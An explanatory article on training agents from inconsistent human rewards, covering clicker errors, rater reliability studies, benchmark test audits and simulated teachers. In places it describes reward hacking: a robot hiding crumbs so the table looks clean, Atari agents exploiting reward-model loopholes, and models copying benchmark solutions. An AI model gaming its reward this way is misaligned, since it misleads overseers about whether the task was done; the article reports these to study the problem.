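# Learning from unreliable human feedback: reinforcement learning when a person gives rewards inconsistently

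## A person with a button and an agent that learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers that score what it has just done. In many textbook problems a fixed rule computes the reward, such as the score in a video game or the result of a chess game. In other problems a person has to supply it, for instance by watching the agent and pressing a button whenever it does well. People forget, make mistakes, react late and change their minds, and the agent may have no other source of information about the task. How much these lapses matter and what engineers can do about them are practical questions, because developers train both robots and the language models behind chat assistants on human judgements.

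### States, actions and rewards

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings. Over many episodes (complete runs of the task), the policy settles on turning the heater on when the room is cold and keeping it off when the room is warm, because this brings more reward.

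Heating a very cold room earns nothing for several steps, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would see no point in starting. The agent therefore maximises a sum of future rewards,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 0.73 of its face value. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the discounted sum that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

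Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, estimates these values and then picks the action with the highest one. After each step, which took the agent from state s to state s′ and brought reward r, it adjusts one entry in its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. At first, a reward at the end of a long task raises only the value of the last action. On later visits, the "max" term carries that higher value into the update for the preceding action, so the reward gradually spreads back to the beginning. A reward the agent should not have received spreads in the same way. The agent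 also takes a random action now and then to keep discovering alternatives.

Policy-gradient methods can do without a table of values and change the policy directly. The agent acts for a while, adds up the discounted reward G that followed each action, and shifts the policy's parameters θ so as to make that action more probable in proportion to G:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

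In practice, engineers usually subtract an average from G, so that actions that did better than usual become more likely and the rest become less likely. Both methods use the reward only as a number, so a reward given by mistake has the same effect as an intended reward of the same value.

### Why a person holds the button

Taylor (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that a human currently has to define the reward function. For some tasks, nobody knows how to do this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what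 people wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't solve the problem if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's.

It is often easier to judge behavior than to specify or demonstrate it. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the person to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful comments. In the method they call learning from evaluative feedback, the person watches the agent and reacts immediately to what it does.

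Animal trainers have worked this way for decades. A clicker is a small plastic device that makes a short, sharp sound when the trainer presses it. In the procedure described in *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018), the trainer clicks immediately after the wanted behaviour and then gives the animal food. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained in a 1951 magazine article that food often cannot reach the animal at the right moment, whereas a sound can, even from a distance. Before training starts, the trainer repeatedly pairs the click with food, with the aim of making the click itself rewarding.

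Studies disagree on whether the click speeds up learning, despite its popularity. Most of the controlled studies that Dorey and Cox reviewed found no advantage over food alone. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, ran three experiments with shelter puppies and also found no significant advantage. Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, did find an advantage. The 14 dogs that learned to locate an odour with a clicker needed fewer trials than the 14 that got only a ball.

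This dispute doesn't arise for a software agent, because the click is itself the reward, a 1 that goes straight into the formulas above. For a dog, the click signals that food is coming, and trainers try to keep that signal reliable. One manual that Dorey and Cox quote tells trainers to give the food even after a mistaken click.

### Five ways for a click to go wrong

A person gives the agent one unit of reward by pressing a button. Each press is a click, and the absence of a click is silence. The *true reward* for a piece of behaviour is what a careful, fully informed person would give it. The *observed reward* is what the agent receives. Two probabilities describe the simplest ways they can differ. The *hit rate*, h, is the probability of a click when the behaviour deserves one, and the *false-click rate*, f, is the probability of a click when it does not. A perfect clicker has h = 1 and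 f = 0.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) offers a model of how such rates might arise. The trainer first judges whether an action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who judges the action correct still stays silent with probability μ⁺. A correct action therefore earns a reward with probability h = (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺), and an incorrect one with probability f = ε(1 − μ⁺). Reluctance to press the button lowers both rates, while poor judgement lowers h and raises f. The model has no separate term for accidental presses, which would raise f alone.

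If the table-cleaning robot wipes the table properly while the person is looking at a phone, the agent records a zero that should have been a one. This is a *missed click*. A *false click* happens when the person presses the button for behaviour that didn't deserve a reward, either because their thumb slips or because they mistake a smeared surface for a clean one in bad light.

Behaviour analysts, who study the same mistakes in therapists and parents, call withholding an earned reward an omission error and giving an unearned one a commission error. O'Neill, Rey and colleagues (2026) tested both at once in *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement*. Eleven people could earn points by leaving an on-screen button alone for two seconds at a time, and a program made both kinds of error at set rates. For most participants, the treatment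 still worked when the program rewarded not pressing with probability 0.6 and pressing with probability 0.4. It failed for most of them when the two probabilities were swapped.

Missed and false clicks are *random errors* if their probability depends only on whether the behaviour deserves a click, not on other details of how the robot did the task.

A *late click* comes a second or two after the good stroke, when the robot has already lifted the cloth, so the agent attributes the reward to the lifting. Working out which earlier action a reward was for is called credit assignment, and it is hard even when rewards arrive on time. Lazarowski and colleagues describe the same problem in dogs, where a ball that arrives late can reinforce whatever the dog did between finding the odour and getting the ball.

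A *changing standard* need not be a mistake. Gilchrist and colleagues taught puppies to sit for one second, then four, then seven, so a short sit that earned food early in training earned none later. Trainers call this gradual raising of the standard shaping. The puppies' trainer followed a fixed rule, but a person who is tired, or who has come to expect more of the robot, may change the standard without noticing. The same behaviour then earns a click one day and none the next. Unless the agent's state includes some information about the person's current standard, the agent cannot tell from a handful of such cases whether the standard has changed or the person missed a click.

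Finally, the robot may push the crumbs under a plate. The table looks clean, so the person clicks in good faith. This is a *click earned by appearance*. A single f no longer describes the error, because the chance of a false click is close to zero when the table is visibly dirty and close to one when the crumbs are hidden. The error is *behaviour-dependent*, meaning that some behaviours make it more likely than others, so an agent that maximises clicks can learn to cause it. Clicking faster or paying closer attention does not help as long as the person judges only by what is in view.

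### The corridor

A small invented example can put numbers on some of these faults. An agent stands in a corridor with a goal four steps away. At each step it can move one square forward, move one square back or stay where it is. The episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, so a policy that never takes it there can keep it in the corridor indefinitely.

The person means to click only when the agent arrives at the goal. They click on arrival with probability h = 0.8, and if they miss that moment, they can't make up for it later. On any other step, they click by accident with probability f = 0.05, whatever the agent does. The discount factor is 0.95, so a click on the first step counts in full, and a click on each later step is worth 0.95 times as much as one on the step before.

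All errors in the corridor are random, and nothing marks a click as intended or accidental. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else. The best policy under this reward is to walk straight to the goal, because each extra step reduces the reward's value.

### The button in present practice

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down beneath a chat assistant's answers are the closest everyday equivalent of the button. Unlike the button, they let the user express disapproval as well as approval, and one press rates an entire answer, even if some of its sentences are good and others bad.

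Training directly on presses like these, one for each thing the agent does, would take far too much human time. Christiano and colleagues put the need of many systems at hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and their remedy has become standard. They showed people pairs of short film clips of the agent, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. On these answers they trained a *reward model*, a learned predictor of human judgements that supplies rewards in the person's place. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score r̂, and the training adjusts the scores until they account for the choices, on the assumption that

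$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

where each sum runs over the moments of one clip. The agent then learns from r̂ by ordinary reinforcement learning. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought it close to the performance of an agent that received the real reward. Because r̂ keeps changing as new comparisons come in, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which they expected to cope better with a moving reward.

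Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this procedure to language models, with written answers in place of film clips. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT followed, on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Lambert explains that standard RLHF treats the whole answer as one action, gives it one score and does not discount rewards. A late click is therefore unlikely to be a problem, and there is no sequence of steps like the walk down the corridor, but the other four faults remain possible.

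A *verifier* is an automatic grader that marks an answer right or wrong. It can be a set of software tests, a comparison with a known solution, or another model acting as judge. Lambert traces the rise of training with verifiers from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers added a short final stage of it on about 10,000 prompts, to DeepSeek R1, whose developers used it on a large scale to train reasoning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, credits verified rewards with much of the success of reasoning models in mathematics and code, but adds that they make reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task, a more prominent problem. A verifier is more like the button than a reward model is, because it either gives a reward or withholds it. So h becomes the probability that the verifier passes a correct answer, and f the probability that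 it passes a wrong one.

The comparison is loose because a person with a clicker rewards single moments, so one slip of the thumb goes straight into one update of the agent. A reward model averages many judgements before the agent learns from any of them, so the others can outweigh a stray one. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Averaging does not remove an error that most of the judges share. If they tend to prefer a table that only looks clean, the reward model will score such a table highly every time the agent produces one. A fixed set of software tests is just as consistent, and a faulty program that passes once will normally pass again. The false clicks in the corridor occur independently at random at each step, so they describe a distracted person much better than they describe a reward model or a set of tests.

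## How reliable people and automatic graders are

The person in the corridor example errs at fixed rates and intends to click only for success. Few of the real people whom researchers have watched reward learning agents behave like that. Their error rates drift within a single session, and many use the button to give hints or encouragement, which the learning algorithm treats as ordinary reward.

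### Training a simulated agent

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. At any moment, participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could attach it to an object, such as the bowl. The algorithm ignored the object, and the experimenters recorded it only to learn what people meant. They described the rewards to participants as feedback and told them they could not tell Sophie what to do.

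Many participants tried to use rewards to guide Sophie's next action anyway. Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf and the trainer rewards an empty bowl that is still on it. The reward must be a hint to pick up the bowl, since Sophie hasn't yet done anything useful with it that would earn praise. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards of this kind to the bowl or the baking tray. Q-learning, however, uses these rewards to strengthen whatever Sophie did last.

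On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants leaned towards positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so her improvement doesn't fully explain the bias. Some told the experimenters that they expected encouragement to work better. Others may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. Follow-up experiments described on the website CogSci Summaries lend some support to this second explanation. When Sophie could undo an unwanted action, participants felt less ignored and Sophie learned faster.

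The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, and for many participants it approached or passed one. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of giving feedback. People said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. The hit rate therefore rose as the trainer's picture of the learner changed, and a correct step was more likely to go unrewarded early in the session. This pattern suits Q-learning poorly, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. Still, all but one of the participants taught the task successfully, so these habits did not prevent learning in a small kitchen.

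*How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, examined whether an agent's designer can get people to give feedback more often. In two experiments, students trained an agent to play Tetris by pressing one key for positive feedback and another for negative feedback. The agent used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's reward for each possible move and picks the move with the highest prediction. In the first experiment, 27 students knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed that they were commenting on a recording. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or how well their agents performed.

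In the second experiment, with 79 students, some of the agents were designed to play worse whenever the trainer's feedback became rare, to attract the trainer's attention. Across all the students, this made no significant difference to how often they gave feedback, and the agents that always played their best move learned better. Knox and colleagues still conclude that playing worse increases feedback. I would not put much weight on this conclusion, because their evidence is a comparison restricted to successful trainers, 10 in one group and 16 in the other, and the difference was only marginally significant.

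A change in the wording of the instructions may have had a bigger effect. The first experiment told students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and the second told them to press if they felt it was necessary. Students gave feedback less often in the second experiment, although they were not assigned at random between the two. Trainers' results also varied widely. Late in the second experiment, 23 agents cleared at most one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100, with very few in between.

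Outside the laboratory, people respond far less often. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a chat agent that they released in May 2000 into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where any user could reward or punish it. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other or starting a round of wordplay. Over five months it took 63,123 such actions and collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so about 95% of the actions drew no response. Most users lost interest quickly. Of the 254, 218 responded 20 times or fewer, while one responded 594 times.

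Cobot learned to choose wordplay with probability 0.99 for the enthusiast, who liked it, even though its average reward fell over the five months. In a textbook problem, that fall would mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues suggest that the reward fell because people got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and because satisfied people saw no need to keep saying so. Sophie's trainers, by contrast, gave more feedback as they saw progress, but they were paid according to the result and had only one session.

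### The same person, asked twice

In all these experiments the agent was changing while people judged it, so it is hard to tell whether a person was inconsistent or was responding sensibly to the agent's changes. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, avoided this problem by showing people the same behaviour twice. Ninety crowdworkers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The workers were not told that the second hundred clips were identical to the first. Half the workers marked each clip as good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

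The workers who had two options gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips, on average. Suppose that a person gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.763,$$

which gives e ≈ 0.14. This is higher than the 5–10% of labelling errors found in experiments with Atari games, and the robot's task could hardly have been simpler. The calculation does not yield h or f, however. Someone who consistently misjudges a certain kind of movement agrees with themselves perfectly. Someone who ignores the clips and presses "good" 90% of the time at random agrees with themselves 82% of the time.

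With the 11-point scale, only 25.2% of the ratings matched exactly, but 77.7% came within two points of each other. The finer scale mostly exposed small differences that a choice between two buttons hides, rather than making people less reliable. But it also makes scores harder to compare between people, because one person may give a 7 where another would give a 5. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports large differences of this kind in aesthetic judgements. Annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%.

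Yu and colleagues also found that a person's standard can change within half an hour. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average judgement shifted by more than about a tenth between the first and second viewings, more often upwards than downwards. To use the ratings despite this, they wrote a filter called STEADY. It sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative group, placing each new rating where it keeps the two groups furthest apart, and gives more weight to ratings that clearly belong to one group. On a task with possible scores from −50 to 14, robots trained on the filtered ratings scored about 4 points higher than robots trained on good-or-bad feedback. Robots trained on the unfiltered ratings had no such advantage.

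People seem no steadier when they judge language models' answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had originally found one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had found it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, and ten people is a small sample.

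People's consistency depends on what they are asked to judge, though. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and when they saw a pair again, none changed their rating by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

Asking people to explain their choices does not reliably catch mistakes either. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials the experimenters secretly swapped the responses after the choice. Some participants did not notice and justified the response they had rejected.

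### Wrong beliefs about the task

An attentive, consistent person can also be wrong. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, nearly all of them at Arizona State University (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, IJCAI 2026). The participants helped to plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Half read that the ground was stable and that walking along an edge was completely safe. The other half read that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the drop. Both groups had the same goal, and neither saw the elf walk.

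Participants then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a proposed route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. In all three, those who believed the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes. The change in belief accounted for a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations in the feedback, and the kind of feedback made no significant difference. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured belief did not explain, so some participants may just have followed what they took to be a recommendation.

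Shaheen and colleagues did not train an agent on this feedback, but the likely effect is clear. If the ground is stable, a trainer who thinks it is unstable will withhold the click from every short route along an edge. This error is behaviour-dependent, so collecting more clicks from the same person would only increase the agent's confidence that people prefer detours. Real misconceptions are probably subtler than the one in this trial, and they may fade once people see what happens, unless caution keeps the agent from ever trying the short route.

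### Disagreement between people

Developers of language models usually collect judgements from many people and report how often they agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so researchers often also give a figure corrected for chance. One such figure, Fleiss' kappa, is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs of answers, but participants in the swapping experiment matched the existing labels of a well-known preference dataset only 56.1% of the time.

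Agreement rates depend heavily on how many people take part and which answers they can give. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five annotators for each turn of a conversation and found full agreement on only about a quarter of the items. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite sides in only 10% of cases. In most of the other disagreements, one of them had declared a tie.

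None of these figures is an error rate. If one user always clicks for the shorter answer and another always clicks for the longer one, both have h = 1 and f = 0 by their own standards, yet they disagree about every pair of answers that differ in length. There is no single true reward here, because two careful, fully informed people would give different ones. Asking more people would show how common each preference is, but it wouldn't make either one a mistake.

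The agreement rate alone cannot show whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different tastes. Two people who share a standard and each err 14% of the time will agree on about 76% of pairs. So will two people who never err but have different tastes about 24% of the pairs. To tell error from taste, researchers have to ask the same people again, though few datasets include such repeats, or look at what people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined samples of disagreements from two datasets by hand. Many were about how an answer was organised, personal taste, or whether and how a model should refuse a request. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. Cobot's designers had already acted on this distinction by learning a separate policy for each user and mixing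 the policies of whoever was in the room.

### Automatic graders

Language models used as judges don't get tired or bored, but their verdicts can still be inconsistent. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two such judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time, far more often than two people did. However, one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, kept its verdict on significance and clarity only 72–76% of the time when the experimenters reversed the order of the two ideas it was comparing.

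A perfectly repeatable judge can still be inaccurate. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found a language model more repeatable than people at assessing scientific articles, but warns that a model can repeat the same bias in every run. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, automatic judges favoured answers that drew on a user's personal history substantially more often than the users themselves did. Training a model against those judges would tend to reward it for bringing up the user's history, even when the user didn't want it to.

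Software tests are the strictest kind of verifier, and OpenAI audited two well-known collections of them in 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes tests the model has not seen. Three experts had vetted each problem before the collection appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

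They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one description mentioned one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

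These are missed clicks, but they are not random, because a model that remembers the original solution from its training data can avoid them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out. The 59.4% also applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole collection, and the audit did not look for flaws in the other 362.

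OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

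This audit also found false clicks, because some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. This was the problem engineers named most often in 9.4% of all the tasks, while agents did so in 4.1%, so even the auditors disagreed about how common it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solutions from the projects' own histories. Better tests would not have prevented this, since the copied code was presumably correct.

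Developers use both collections as test sets to compare models, so the audits show how graders fail but do not measure an error rate in training. A 30% share of broken tasks also cannot be converted into a value of h or f, because a broken task can still pass some correct solutions and fail some wrong ones. The pattern of the errors does carry over to training. For example, tests that require the name `get_annotation` will fail every correct solution without it, however often the agent tries.

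## How toy environments imitate an unreliable person

OpenAI needed teams of engineers to find out which of a grader's verdicts were wrong, and studies of human trainers face the same problem. Researchers can count the rewards that Cobot's users gave, but they don't know how many of them Cobot deserved. To measure how errors affect learning, researchers therefore usually replace the person with a program, a simulated clicker, which many papers call an oracle or a simulated teacher. They put the agent in a small artificial world whose true reward they wrote themselves, so they can check every click against the behaviour that prompted it, change one fault while keeping the others fixed, and repeat the training as often as they like.

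### Building a simulated clicker

The experimenter first chooses a world small enough to train many agents in, but where mistakes have consequences. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated robot that cleans a table. A cup stands on one half of the table, and the robot has to move it to wipe both halves with a sponge. The task has seven actions, such as picking up an object or moving the arm to the left, and 53 possible states. The true reward is 1 for a clean table, −1 for a mistake that makes the task impossible to finish, such as wiping where the cup stands, and −0.01 for every other step. Other researchers use Pac-Man, Frogger, gridworlds that hide the reward from the agent, or toy worlds that corrupt the reward.

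Next, the experimenter works out which actions are right in each state. In the corridor, this is easy to do by hand because only a step forward is ever right. In a larger world, the experimenter can run Q-learning on the true reward and count an action as right if no other action has a higher Q-value in that state.

Cruz and colleagues used agents that had learned the task by themselves as trainers, and found that the best performer was not the best trainer. It had nearly always used the shorter of two ways to clean a table, so it had no useful advice for learners who departed from it. Another agent had earned less reward but had practised both ways, and its learners learned faster and ended up with more reward. A simulated trainer therefore needs correct answers for the states that a bad learner gets into, including those an expert would never visit.

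The clicker takes a few lines of code. In this version, `quality` scores behaviour from 0 to 10, the true standard is 7, `random()` draws a number between 0 and 1, and every entry of `reward_due` starts at zero.

```
standard = 7
for each step t:
    standard = standard + drift              # changing standard
    view = visible_part(behaviour[t])        # click earned by appearance
    if quality(view) >= standard:
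        press = (random() < h)               # if not: missed click
    else:
        press = (random() < f)               # if so: false click
    if press:
        reward_due[t + delay] += 1           # late click
    observed_reward = reward_due[t]
    true_reward = 1 if quality(behaviour[t]) >= 7 else 0
    send observed_reward to the agent
    log observed_reward and true_reward
```

With h = 1, f = 0, no drift, no delay and a full view, the simulated person clicks perfectly. The experimenter can then introduce one fault at a time.

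In the program, h and f are the probabilities that the person clicks after judging an attempt good or bad, respectively. The click rates measured against the true reward can differ from these, because the person can misjudge an attempt. Suppose h = 0.8, f = 0.05, and the robot hides the crumbs in one out of ten failed attempts. Those attempts look good, so they earn a click with probability 0.8, and the false-click rate over all failed attempts is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125. If the robot learns to hide the crumbs every time it fails, the rate rises to 0.8, even though h and f have not changed.

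Many papers set two other numbers instead. The feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that the simulated person responds at all, and the consistency, C, is the probability that a response is correct. These suit a trainer who can both praise and criticise. If only the praise reaches the agent, this is Loftin and colleagues' model in other symbols:

$$h = LC, \qquad f = L(1 - C).$$

A trainer with L = 0.5 and C = 0.9 would click for 45% of good actions and 5% of bad ones. Since h and f add up to L here, and L can't exceed 1, no choice of L and C can produce an overgenerous person with h = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

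The results need baselines for comparison. An agent without feedback shows how much the learner could have achieved alone, and an agent with perfect feedback shows roughly how much feedback could have added.

Finally, the experimenter scores the agent by true reward, because a count of clicks would include the errors under study. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, show how far learned reward can diverge from true reward. They trained agents to play Atari games using a reward model and compared the results with the game's own score. In one test, they stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games, the agent exploited loopholes in the reward model, so the reward it received from the model rose while its game score fell sharply.

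### Frequent advice and accurate advice

In the table-cleaning world, Cruz and colleagues varied L, C and what they called obedience, the probability that the learner does as the trainer suggests. Their trainer tells the learner which action to take next rather than clicking, and the learner also receives the true reward from the environment. They trained 100 agents in each condition.

With L = 0.25, perfect advice (C = 1) helped learners earn much more reward than they did alone, even if they followed it only a quarter of the time. At C = 0.75, most of this benefit was gone. Between C = 0.8 and C = 0.95, learners went from doing about as well as with no trainer to about as well as with a perfect one. More frequent advice made little difference, and at C = 0.75 it slightly reduced the reward. When the advice was poor, learners who ignored most of it did better than those who always followed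 it.

The rules of this world make such a steep change less surprising. Cleaning the table takes at least 13 actions, and a single wrong one can end the attempt. If the trainer speaks on a quarter of the steps and is wrong a quarter of the time, a learner that always obeys follows a wrong instruction on an average of one step in 16. Its chance of getting through 13 steps without such an error is about 43%. If the trainer is right 95% of the time (C = 0.95), the chance is about 85%.

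Clicks may not follow the same pattern. A learner carries out bad advice at once, whereas a false click only shifts an estimate. But the learners that took advice also received the true reward, so they could detect when the advice had led to a blunder, and an agent that learns from clicks alone can't make that correction. I therefore expect the point at which feedback stops helping to differ from task to task, and I would not use C near 0.8 as a general rule.

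### Simulated teachers that compare clips

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so researchers also need simulated people who choose between two clips. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, wrote a set of them that later researchers have borrowed and adapted. Most of the teachers are special cases of one formula, which adds two settings, β and γ, to the one behind Christiano and colleagues' reward model:

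$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_{i,t}$$

Here r is the true reward at each of the H moments of a clip. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the chance of a mistake falls toward zero. A value of γ below 1 makes the early part of a clip count for less, as if the teacher had half forgotten it; this γ is unrelated to the agent's patience. A further setting, ε, is the probability that the teacher gives the opposite of the intended answer.

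| Teacher | What it does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward | β → ∞ |
| Stoc | Chooses at random according to the formula | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough | minimum reward for an answer |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips are about equally good | largest difference that counts as a tie |
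| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | γ = 0.9 |

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains why the wrong answers of two simulated teachers, Stoc and Mistake, pose different problems for a learner. Stoc errs mostly when two clips earned similar rewards. It prefers the worse clip 47.5% of the time if the difference is 0.1 units of reward, but less than 1% of the time if the difference is 5. Mistake is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. Standard reward models are built on the assumption that people choose as Stoc does, so they can average out Stoc's errors, but Mistake's wrong answers about very unequal clips fit no sensible reward function.

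Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods with every teacher on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. For the walking tasks, they divided the agent's true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. For the arm tasks, they measured how often the agent succeeded. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal. They often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, even though Stoc's errors match the reward model's assumptions.

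On the harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, Skip and Equal even gave better results than Oracle. Oracle has to pick a winner when two clips are nearly identical, which may teach the reward model distinctions that don't matter. So a teacher who can decline to answer does less harm than one who guesses. A person with a single button can't decline, because the agent records silence as a zero.

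None of these teachers answers late, changes its standards over time or mistakes a table that only looks clean for a clean one. The Myopic teacher comes closest to making errors that depend on the agent's behaviour, because it overrates clips that start badly and end well.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the B-Pref teachers to work much more like a clicker. The simulated person sees one clip at a time and labels it good if its score passes a threshold and bad otherwise. In the stochastic version, clips near the threshold can get either label. In the mistaken version, the program flips each label with probability ε, so h = 1 − ε and f = ε. This ties the two rates together, so a simulated person who misses many clicks must also give many false ones. Real people need not follow this pattern. Cobot's users, for example, mostly stayed silent, which lowers h without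 raising f.

In more recent simulations, the chance of error depends on what is in the clips. *B-Pref*'s Mistake teacher uses the same ε for every pair, but *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes it a function of the two clips, so the simulated teacher can make more mistakes when the clips look alike or an important detail is hard to notice. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models: the flip probability depends on the content of the two answers and the relation between them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also simulates hostile teachers, which usually prefer the worse clip, by making β negative. The learner can still learn from a hostile teacher if it can work out that it should reverse the teacher's answers.

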